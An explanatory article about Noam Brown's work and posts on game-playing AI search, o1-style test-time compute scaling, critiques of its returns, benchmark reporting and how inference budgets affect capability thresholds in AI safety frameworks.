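# Noam Brown's X account (@polynoamial) on reasoning models and AI progress

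## Who Noam Brown is, and what game-playing AI taught him

Noam Brown is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He became known for programs that beat professional poker players, and he now works on AI models that reason at length before answering. On X, where he posts as @polynoamial, he argues that these models improve when given more computation per question, criticises how the field measures them, and forecasts how fast they will advance.

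Brown uses some technical terms in his posts. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to do tasks. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses to answer a question. For years, models used very little test-time compute. *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford lecture (Brown, 2026), puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent.

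A reasoning model uses much more computation before answering. It writes a long working text, called its chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, drop it and try another. Developers train models to do this well with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score higher.

Brown did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019). At FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, he worked on CICERO (2022), which plays the board game Diplomacy. He moved to OpenAI in July 2023 and worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model, and its successor o3. By September 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, he was working on multi-agent systems, in which many copies of a model work on one task and exchange messages.

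He did none of this alone. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* names Sandholm and Brown as the developers of Libratus. A large team at Meta built CICERO, and Gwern Branwen's *‘MARL’ directory*, a bibliography of multi-agent research, lists the paper under Bakhtin and colleagues. For o1, the title of Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* includes two of his co-workers, and Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, introduces him as "one of the foundational contributors", which seems about right. Brown credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with better judgement on timing. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he recalls expecting that reasoning in language models would take a long time to work out, while Sutskever thought it might not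 be that hard.

### From Claudico to Libratus

When Brown was a student, research groups competed mostly on the size of their poker bots. Their annual tournament, according to Brown's slides, "turned into a competition of scaling models". In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group took its bot Claudico to a Pittsburgh casino to play four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game in which a player can bet everything at any time. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, and players measure their winnings in big blinds. Communications of the ACM reported that Sandholm and his students then scrapped Claudico and started again.

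Brown has often described what changed his mind, including in a TED talk that the note-taking service TwinMind summarised. Claudico took about 10 milliseconds to act, whatever the decision, while the professionals played easy hands in seconds and slowed down for hard ones. So Brown tried letting a bot compute for 20 seconds per hand. It improved as much as it would have if he had made the model 100,000 times larger and trained it 100,000 times more. He thought the result was a bug. By comparison, he had scaled his models up by a factor of 100 over the first three years of his doctorate and several papers.

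Poker bots of that generation did nearly all their work before the match. They played against themselves on a supercomputer, stored the resulting strategy and looked up their moves at the table. But heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to go through, so the stored strategy has to be for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that Libratus's stored strategy, called the blueprint, sorts the 2.4 billion possible hand situations on the last betting round into 1.25 million groups.

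Libratus followed its blueprint only early in a hand. From the third of the four betting rounds, or sooner if little of the game remained, it built a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand, without lumping cards together, and worked out a new strategy for it. If the opponent then bet an amount that wasn't in the model, Libratus solved the remainder again with that bet included. "Search" during play here means computing an answer for the current situation, whereas programs of Claudico's generation mostly looked up an answer to a similar one.

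Chess programs had done something like this for decades, but poker is harder because of the hidden cards. A chess program can analyse the position on the board and ignore how it arose, but the right bet with a strong hand in poker depends on what the same player would have done with a weak one. If he bets only when he is strong, his opponent folds. Earlier bots that searched during play avoided this problem by assuming that the opponent would keep to the blueprint, but an opponent who noticed could depart from it.

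Brown and Sandholm fixed this by adding a choice to the problem being solved. For each hand the opponent might hold, the opponent can either enter the newly modelled remainder of the game or take the payoff that the blueprint predicts for that hand. A solution to this enlarged problem cannot leave the opponent much better off than before, because the solver would have to make entering more attractive than the old payoff. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses than perfect play would against an opponent who knows all its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimated payoffs are off by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the newly modelled parts of the game.

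They first tested this on simplified versions of poker, small enough to compute exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Search happened once, at the start of the last betting round. "Unsafe" search is the older method, which assumes the opponent follows the blueprint.

| | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
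| No search | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe search | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe search | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe search cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Unsafe search did even better in one game, but in another it made the bot almost ten times as exploitable as it was with no search. Extra computation during play helped reliably only after the researchers had found the right thing to compute, a qualification that short accounts of the poker work tend to omit. In another test, the opponent could make a bet that wasn't in the bot's model. Rounding the bet to the nearest size in the model gave an exploitability of 1,465, while solving again after each such bet reduced it to 119.

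Libratus then played the full game against Baby Tartanian8, the group's own champion bot from 2016. Using only the blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15, which is indistinguishable from a tie. With the full search, it won by 63 thousandths, give or take 28.

In January 2017 Libratus played four professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It beat each of them and won overall by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown had been far from sure that it would win. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 interview, he describes working almost nonstop for a year as an unknown graduate student. He says he had no budget to hire human players as testers, and the game involved so much luck that matches against older bots gave only a rough idea of the bot's strength. His main fear was that people would adapt and find weaknesses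 in its play.

The comparison with Baby Tartanian8 is better evidence of how much search helps than the two casino matches are, because Brown and Sandholm switched the search on and off in the same program. A lot besides search changed between Claudico's loss of 9.1 and Libratus's win of 14.7. Building Libratus took some 15 million core-hours of supercomputer time, against two or three million for Claudico. Libratus also had a module that worked overnight, filling in the blueprint for bet sizes that the professionals had favoured during the day. Only two of the four humans, Dong Kim and Jason Les, played in both matches.

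Pluribus extended the approach to six-player poker in 2019. Its stored strategy took eight days to compute and would have cost only about $144 at market rates, and the program also searched during play. The theoretical guarantees behind Libratus don't hold with more than two players, but Pluribus still beat professionals.

### The July 2023 thread

Brown announced his move to OpenAI in a thread on X that outlined most of what he has argued since. He began with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and pondered for about a minute before each move. To show how much this pondering helped, Brown cited its successor AlphaGo Zero, which he put at about 5,200 Elo with search and about 3,000 without. He wrote that the difference was equivalent to scaling up pretraining, the large first stage of training, by about 100,000 times. The methods so far had been specific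 to each game. If researchers could find a general version, he wrote, language models might one day be "1,000x better than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model.

The Elo figures hold up. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its neural network playing alone, choosing whichever move it rated most probable. The full program used the same network to look ahead. It played out many possible continuations, spent more of its effort on the promising ones and let the results decide the move. (The ratings come from games at five seconds a move, so the minute in Brown's thread belongs to a different contest.)

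Elo is a rating scale from chess on which the gap between two players predicts their results. For a gap of D points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.24, or roughly one game in four. Brown's rounded gap of 2,200 points gives about 3 in a million (1 in 10^5.5, or about 316,000), and the unrounded gap of 2,130 gives about 5 in a million. Nobody has played the millions of games needed to observe such a rate, so these figures are extrapolations. Still, AlphaGo Zero's network rated almost 700 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol when it played without search, and over 1,400 points above it with search.

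Silver and colleagues give the two ratings, but Brown made the conversion to a factor of 100,000 in pretraining. His conversion in effect assumes that each doubling of pretraining adds about 130 Elo points (100,000 is between 16 and 17 doublings) and that this would continue far beyond any network that anyone had trained. The network that scored 3,055 also learned during training to imitate moves that search had picked, so "without search" describes only how it played in the rating games. These caveats don't make the effect small, but the 100,000 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

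The phrase "1,000x better than GPT-4" has no unit or scale, so one can check whether later models could do things that GPT-4 could not, but not whether they were 1,000 times better.

### Why games were an uncertain guide

In Go, a program can compute the exact position that follows each move, and the rules determine who won at the end. Lookahead depends on both. A model drafting a legal argument has no such rules to determine what follows from a sentence or whether the finished argument succeeds, so it was unclear in 2023 what a search over sentences would look for.

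Five months before the thread, while still at Meta, Brown had already said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the poker and Go methods were "always relatively domain specific", and he called the use of extra computation in language models a big open question. The poker methods did not even work for all games. As he explained to Latent Space, a player in two-player hold'em can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to track every one. In Stratego, with 40 concealed pieces, the number of possibilities is close to 40 factorial, too many for the poker methods to handle.

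Self-play, the other half of the recipe, has a similar limit. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, programs that learn by playing against themselves converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is the goal in Go. Brown told Latent Space that this goal stops being useful outside such games, and that the same kind of self-play in mathematics would produce "really weird behavior". In the interview that The Transcript Desk published, he said that learning from scratch had also disappointed in the video game StarCraft, probably because a player has so many possible actions.

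CICERO came closest to connecting game-playing AI with language models. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private messages and then move all at once, so a program has to talk as well as plan. CICERO's planning system chose moves, and its language model wrote messages to fit them. It placed in the top 10% of human players. But the planner searched over moves in a game with fixed rules, and the language model did no comparable search of its own.

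By then there were some encouraging results in language too. In 2022, researchers found that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. Google's Minerva model improved from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it generated many solutions and gave the most common answer. But that gain flattened out before 100 samples, as Brown points out in his slides, and it was far smaller than the gain from search in Go. He has since added that reasoning helps only if the underlying model is already fairly capable, a condition that was not apparent from games. He told Latent Space that a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years, and that reasoning would similarly have added almost nothing to GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

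His work on games gave Brown good reason to look for a general method, though it was far from certain that he would find one. He was betting that he would, and had said so publicly before OpenAI hired him to work on it.

### What kind of source the account is

Since July 2023, Brown has been writing about the products of his employer, OpenAI, which affects how to read his posts. They are worth reading because he sees results early and understands them, but he also has an interest in how those results look and cannot share everything. Asked in the interview from The Transcript Desk what OpenAI's internal tests involve, he replied, "Yeah, I probably can't say."

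Many of his posts concern models that OpenAI had not yet released, so outsiders could not test the claims when he made them. The same is true of his longer interviews. When Patel interviewed him in September 2026 about a system of 10,000 AI agents, Patel prefaced his questions by noting that no outsiders had seen how it worked. Some claims could be checked later, once a model came out or someone published a proof, and those deserve more weight than the rest.

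A post also has little room for conditions. In the July 2023 thread, Brown gives the 100,000 figure without the assumptions behind it. Many people now read his posts in archives or quoted in articles, which may omit replies that narrowed a claim. His slides and interviews often supply what a post left out. In them he also brings up his own mistakes, including his early doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

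## The 2024 claim that models do better the longer they think

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and Brown explained the idea behind it in a thread on X. He wrote that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to "think" in a private chain of thought before responding, and that "the longer it thinks, the better it does on reasoning tasks". He also wrote that "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining", since developers could now use more computing power for each answer as well as for building the model.

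Brown also said that o1 thought for seconds, but that OpenAI was aiming for later versions that would think for "hours, days, even weeks". He said answers would cost more, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, for "breakthrough batteries" or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He asked the same question about the Riemann hypothesis and life-saving drugs in his 2026 lecture slides.

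### The o1 chart

The main evidence was a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, against compute. One panel covers training compute and the other test-time compute, and in both the dots climb roughly along a straight line. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed amount. As a formula:

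score ≈ a + b·log10(compute)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the starting score. Suppose a model scores 40 and has b = 10. It would need 10 times the compute to reach 50, 100 times to reach 60 and 1,000 times to reach 70. If an answer cost $1 at a score of 40, it would cost $1,000 at 70. The formula can only hold over a middle range, because no score can exceed 100%.

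The actual slope was steeper than that. In *How well does RL scale*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing that 100 times the test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. He finds similar slopes for many other models and tests, though some level off below 80%.

Using more compute per question had helped language models before o1. Minerva's gain on MATH came from majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers. Voting stops helping early because each attempt starts from scratch. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. More votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Even with unlimited votes, the model solves only the problems where the right answer is already its most likely one. In a long chain of thought, by contrast,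 the model can notice a mistake and change its answer.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, scored 9.3% on the AIME with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote over 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt. Voting raised o1's score to 83.3%, and picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, which suggests that o1 often found right answers that voting would have discarded. These results don't isolate the effect of thinking time, because OpenAI had also trained o1 differently and did not publish how many tokens either model used.

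The remark about pretraining is true in the narrow sense that developers had gained another way to improve results, but pretraining still mattered. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models with more training compute score higher at any given level of inference compute. It estimates that a developer who cuts training compute to a tenth must use roughly 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

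### Toby Ord's objection

In January 2025 Ord criticized the chart itself in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. Charts with a logarithmic scale usually have it on the vertical axis, to fit exponential growth on the page, and a straight line on such a chart understates how fast things are growing. OpenAI had put the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, where a straight line makes the results look better than they are. Ord wrote that the chart really shows "a disappointing logarithmic increase in capabilities", with costs rising exponentially for each equal gain.

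The compute needed often rises like that when someone tries the same basic approach over and over. Ord compared o1 with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. The paper's curves also look straight between about 20% and 80%. Such a line can appear when problems vary enormously in difficulty. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will probably solve it within a few hundred attempts, while one it solves once in 1,000 tries takes ten times as many. If there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solutions, even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve.

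OpenAI gave an example in its announcement of o1. Under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, close to the median contestant. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, even without a method for choosing which programs to submit.

Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have taken so long to build it. But he complained that nobody could tell from the chart, because its compute axis had no numbers.

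He was also unimpressed by the apparent leap to o3, which OpenAI showed three months later. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and language models found hard, the best score rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3. But the published results included no comparison of the two at the same cost. The most expensive o3 runs used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 runs and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for about $3. OpenAI had also trained that version of o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles. Ord estimated that the compute cost of a given result falls about fourfold each year as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes five years, so he took the 88% as an indication of what would be affordable around 2030. He thought o3 was probably better value than o1, but had too little data to be sure.

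A curve with a steeper slope or a higher ceiling would have impressed him. He gave the example of alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. At its best it halves the exponent, so a search of a million positions shrinks to about a thousand. He thought it a much smaller achievement to move the whole curve to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor.

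### What newer models get from the same compute

Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that o3 thinks longer than o1-preview on some questions, but not radically longer, and that o3 is "way better" because it has become better at thinking, which he thought people underrated. He offered no curves to support this, and the opposing view at that point rested on an outsider's reading of an incomplete chart.

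METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, now offers some outside support. It sees some reason to believe that new models improve most on earlier ones when spending is high, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. That would be the higher ceiling Ord had asked for.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026) offers an explanation of how the limit on useful thinking time rose. He says early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped improving once they thought for longer than they had in training. A model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens would gain nothing from using a million. Some newer models do keep improving well past their training lengths, which he thinks developers began to master only within the previous year, and perhaps only in some subjects. Companies do not publish their training lengths,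 so he is inferring this without inside information. If he is right, "the longer it thinks, the better it does" was true of o1 only up to a limit that Brown did not mention in his thread, and letting o1 run for a week would have wasted money.

Another reply to the worry about costs is that people are giving models bigger jobs. A human programmer who works twice as long also costs twice as much, and nobody calls that diminishing returns. In February 2026 Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* used made-up data to sketch how this might look for AI. Cost rises in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, after which each further gain costs more and more. For better models, that point comes at longer tasks. Ord commented on the essay that the real data for the early stretch looked even better. By eye, he put some models at a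 slope of 5 or more on a chart with both axes logarithmic, which would mean that doubling the spending lets a model handle tasks at least 32 times as long.

So Ord's stronger suspicion, that rising scores might mostly reflect rising budgets, looks less plausible than it did in January 2025. His arithmetic is still sound. METR reports that roughly logarithmic returns remain common in test-time scaling results, and MIRI found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. He was also right that comparing two models at different budgets is a poor way to tell which is better.

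A thousandfold cost may be acceptable for a proof, which someone has to find only once, and Brown chose examples of this kind in 2024. It isn't acceptable for a question that millions of people ask every day, unless prices fall fast. Brown is far more optimistic about prices than Ord. He wrote on one slide that a capability costing $1 million today "might cost $100 next year", a 10,000-fold drop, whereas Ord assumed a fourfold one. The slide includes no data, and the figure is best read as an illustration.

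### Tasks with no easy check

Another objection starts from a point Brown himself made to Sequoia Capital soon after o1 came out, that reasoning helps when a correct answer is easier to recognise than to produce. A finished Sudoku is easy to check, so someone with unlimited time could go through the possibilities until one worked. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan couldn't work it out in two years of thought. Brown said this difference between recognising and producing answers was a big part of why o1 was strong in science and mathematics. In OpenAI's blind comparison, human graders strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

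Sceptics concluded that the method would stay limited to a few subjects, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the right one or run a program against tests, but it has no such way to mark an essay. In May 2025 Brown told Latent Space that Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds, was an "existence proof" that the method can work where results are harder to score. He said there is no simple measure of the best possible report, but the tool does very well and people like using it.

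It counts against the strictest form of the objection, that a model can only improve where a machine can mark answers right or wrong, but it proves less than Brown suggested. One of the hosts asked whether users could tell a good report from one that merely looked good, and Brown said they could. But reports are easier to judge than to write, which puts them closer to Sudoku than to naming the capital of Bhutan on his scale. Parts of a report are also easy to check, such as whether a cited page exists or a date is correct. Brown didn't say how OpenAI had scored reports during training, so his listeners couldn't know how much of the score came from such checks.

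The tool's popularity also doesn't show that longer thinking made the reports good, because Deep Research also reads a lot of web pages, which would improve almost anyone's report. Brown cited no test that separates the two effects. Such a test would have to give the same model the same web access, vary only how long it thinks, and have experts grade the reports without knowing how long the model had thought.

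A milder version of the objection still looks reasonable in late 2026. Tillman expects extra compute to keep improving models' results longest in areas like mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. He expects other subjects to follow as models get better at judging fine differences in quality.

### Cost, waiting and parallel agents

When Latent Space asked what might stop test-time compute from scaling, Brown first cited cost. He said that each step from minutes to hours to days of thinking costs more, and at some point nobody will pay for the next one. He called this a soft barrier because models were also learning to do more with the same compute.

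He seemed more worried about waiting. When a model takes three weeks to answer, its developers need at least three weeks to find out whether a change worked. They can run some experiments side by side, but often they need the result of one before they can design the next. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning the best reason to think advanced AI is further off than he expects. His colleagues had already met the problem on a smaller scale. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team behind OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model says evaluation became a bottleneck when thinking time went from seconds to hours.

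Brown gave drug discovery as an example of a field where waiting could be a serious problem. Even if a model comes up with a drug quickly, it takes a long time to learn whether the drug extends people's lives. He had not mentioned this delay when he wrote about a cancer drug in his 2024 thread.

In 2026, Brown told Patel that nobody wants to wait three years for a response, so many agents can divide the work and run at once, as people do when they found a company. He added that this is "less efficient" than having a single agent do the thinking, because no one agent has all the context.

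These agents cooperate as well as vote, according to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*, a Chinese translation of the interview by 林 (2026). In most systems, a coordinating agent splits up the task and assigns the pieces to other agents, which can't talk to one another. OpenAI instead gives its agents a few basic tools, chiefly one for sending a message straight into another agent's context, and trains them to cooperate. The agents largely decide how to organise themselves.

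Brown says that on some benchmarks four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and that 16 agents are slightly less efficient still. He describes the speed-up as a little below linear, depending on the task, but his four-agent example is well below linear. Four agents who shared the work perfectly would finish in a quarter of the time at no extra cost. He says web searches are very easy to divide and mathematics is fairly easy, but he doubts that 10,000 agents would be much help in writing a novel.

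There is very little evidence at that scale. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens each. According to 林, Brown said that OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent and that it would be very hard to establish how much 10,000 agents add over 1,000, because the experiments cost so much. He gave the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for the result and attributed most of it to a very strong general model. That also qualifies his 2024 remark about pretraining, since extra thinking still depends on a good model.

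### From seconds to weeks

In his lecture slides, Brown sums up the progress since 2024 by how long the models work. o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad for hours. He adds that scaffolds now "operate over days/weeks."

Brown's forecast that models would think for hours came true within a year, as he had described it. The last line of the slide is different because it refers to a scaffold, which is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes notes from one call to the next. In 2024 Brown had said that future versions of o1 would themselves think for days or weeks. Speaking to Latent Space in 2025, he called scaffolds, or harnesses, "a crutch" and said the ideal was to have none. Engineers had built elaborate systems around GPT-4o to make it reason, and reasoning models had made those systems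 unnecessary. He expected the same to happen to newer scaffolds.

By 2026 Brown was distinguishing less sharply between longer thinking and other methods. The abstract of his conference talk in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* groups scaffolds and multi-agent methods with longer chains of thought as ways to get better results from more inference. That grouping makes sense for anyone counting the cost, and a mathematician who wants a proof won't care which method produced it.

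It matters for the claim that models do better the longer they think, though. A scaffold can run for two weeks by calling a model thousands of times for a few minutes each. If it succeeds, that shows software can usefully combine many short efforts into a long one, but a single line of thought might still have stopped improving after an hour. The Navier–Stokes run comes closer to what Brown promised, since it lasted more than three days and the agents organised most of the work themselves. But it spread that work over 10,000 agents, and OpenAI has not reported what one of them would have achieved alone in 88 hours or three weeks.

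## How Brown thinks AI should be measured

When a model's score depends on the money spent running it, two scores are hard to compare without knowing what each run cost. On 21 February 2025 Brown predicted on X that comparing models by a single number would be the next practice to disappear, but it was still in use sixteen months later. In a 2026 interview on the No Priors podcast, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he said that other researchers agreed with him but kept publishing the usual grid of one score per model on each benchmark. They told him that people expect the grid, and people expect it because everyone publishes it. He called this a "bad equilibrium".

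Earlier that February, on the 6th, he had named three tests he thought language models would do poorly on: beating a Zelda video game, making a profit in a prediction market (where people bet on future events) and writing an original, funny stand-up set. In late 2026, there still seems to be no good public evidence on any of them. A fair Zelda run would need to exclude walkthroughs and software written for that game. A trading profit would have to cover the cost of running the model and come from enough bets to rule out luck. For the comedy, someone would have to check that the jokes were new and try them on an audience that didn't know who wrote them.

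### Task length and METR's doubling time

On 11 May 2025 Brown commented on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months. He warned that the finding covered only self-contained coding and machine-learning tasks, and guessed that agents might move faster.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, though the AI may finish much sooner. It fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. This is an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

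Brown's guess about speed looks right. In METR's (2026) original trend, for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. Coverage of METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of four months, which multiplies the horizon by eight in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to the original plot, which must be a slip, but the figure is close to the trend in METR's data from 2024 on. The most recent horizons are less reliable than the earlier ones. In January 2026 METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest, and by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

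His warning has also held up. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's chart give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations estimate a model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, which may account for some of the gap. But the gap is so large that the most likely reason for most of it is that real work is messier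 than benchmark tasks.

### The June 2026 essay

Brown set out his full case on 8 June 2026 in an essay, "Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute", after giving a talk on the subject in April. He wrote it because of the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the benchmark grid, it scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 on some tests, and for a few hours people doubted it was much of an advance. But at its highest setting, GPT-5.4 thought for far longer than GPT-5.5. When Brown compared the two at equal token budgets, GPT-5.5 was well ahead.

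In a hypothetical example, the older model scores 80 with 10 million tokens and the newer one scores 82 with 1 million. The grid shows a gap of two points. If the older model scores only 70 with 1 million tokens, the gap at equal budgets is 12 points.

The example makes an OpenAI product look good, but the rule Brown draws from it would apply equally to a competitor's model. The rule also exposes an easy way to raise a score. A developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best response and report the result as progress. Plotting the score against tokens shows that the five runs used a larger token budget.

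Brown says the usual approach is to let every model think until its score stops rising. That was easy with GPT-3, which soon stopped making progress. He says that current models in a reasonable scaffold can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, which takes more time and money than most testers have. Testers therefore have to stop at some budget, and Brown wants them to state it or, better, show the whole curve of scores at different budgets.

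Brown would accept tokens, cost or time on the horizontal axis, though each has flaws. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Cost allows different models to be compared on one scale, but companies set their own prices and change them. Time depends on the hardware and on how many agents work at once. Parallel agents save time but cost more, so they look better than a single agent when plotted against time and worse when plotted against cost.

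Brown recommends that model developers publish curves of performance against compute. He also says benchmarks and preparedness frameworks should allow for realistic high spending. Preparedness frameworks are policies in which companies say how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them.

### Capability thresholds and the $10 million example

Those frameworks rest on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or delay release. Companies wrote most of the frameworks around 2023. Brown told No Priors that a budget of $10 million would have got little more out of GPT-3 than $10 did, so nobody needed to specify a budget. A current model might fall below a threshold at $10 a task and exceed it at $10,000, so whether it has crossed the threshold depends on the budget. Forethought's *Inference Scaling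 Reshapes AI Governance* had already discussed the consequences for regulation in 2025, but Brown connects the problem to the tests that companies run before a release.

His example is a budget of $10 million. A 100-task test at that price would cost $1 billion to run once, against $100,000 at $1,000 a task. So a developer would test at up to $1,000 and project the rest, across four further factors of ten. Suppose a model completes 10% of the tasks at $10 each, 15% at $100 and 20% at $1,000. It gains five points per factor of ten, and a straight line gives

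20 + 4 × 5 = 40%

at $10 million. If the slope beyond $1,000 is really eight points, the answer is 52%. A small error in the slope grows with every factor of ten, and a developer whose threshold lay at 50% would reach the wrong conclusion.

Safety tests take time as well as money. A month-long run delays them just as it delays research, and Brown says OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. When a command came out that let a model pursue a goal without supervision, people did not see how much it could do until some of their runs had gone on for over a week. Waiting for such results would mean delaying releases, and Brown acknowledges the "competitive pressure" against that. He said he didn't want to wade in on whether companies should release models anyway, which is the decision the thresholds are meant to settle.

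### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Brown had made much the same argument in February 2026, when critics attacked a competitor of OpenAI. On 12 February, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on hard questions, as Payne reported in *Google's new Gemini 3 Deep Think update pushes the boundaries* (2026). It scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, a big jump, but Google released it without safety results. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that skipping them would be "nuts" given that jump. He added that companies that disclose risks get scrutiny, so excusing those that disclose nothing creates bad incentives.

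The critics had a precedent, because Google had published a model card for the previous version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Decoder reported that the safety review had found that version crossing a threshold in the domain that covers chemical and biological weapons. Google had also been late with a model card before. Fortune (2025) found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming", and noted that OpenAI had been late with its own for Deep Research.

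Google had some grounds for treating Deep Think as part of an existing model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls it an "optional setting", and the company had assessed the underlying model in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement and then said that its framework didn't require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would share them. He called both the claim and the delay unacceptable.

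Brown thought the critics were "missing the point". He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's, so the problem was how companies had tested the base model. He thought they should test what it could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a really good scaffold. If companies normally did this, releasing Deep Think would probably make little difference to safety.

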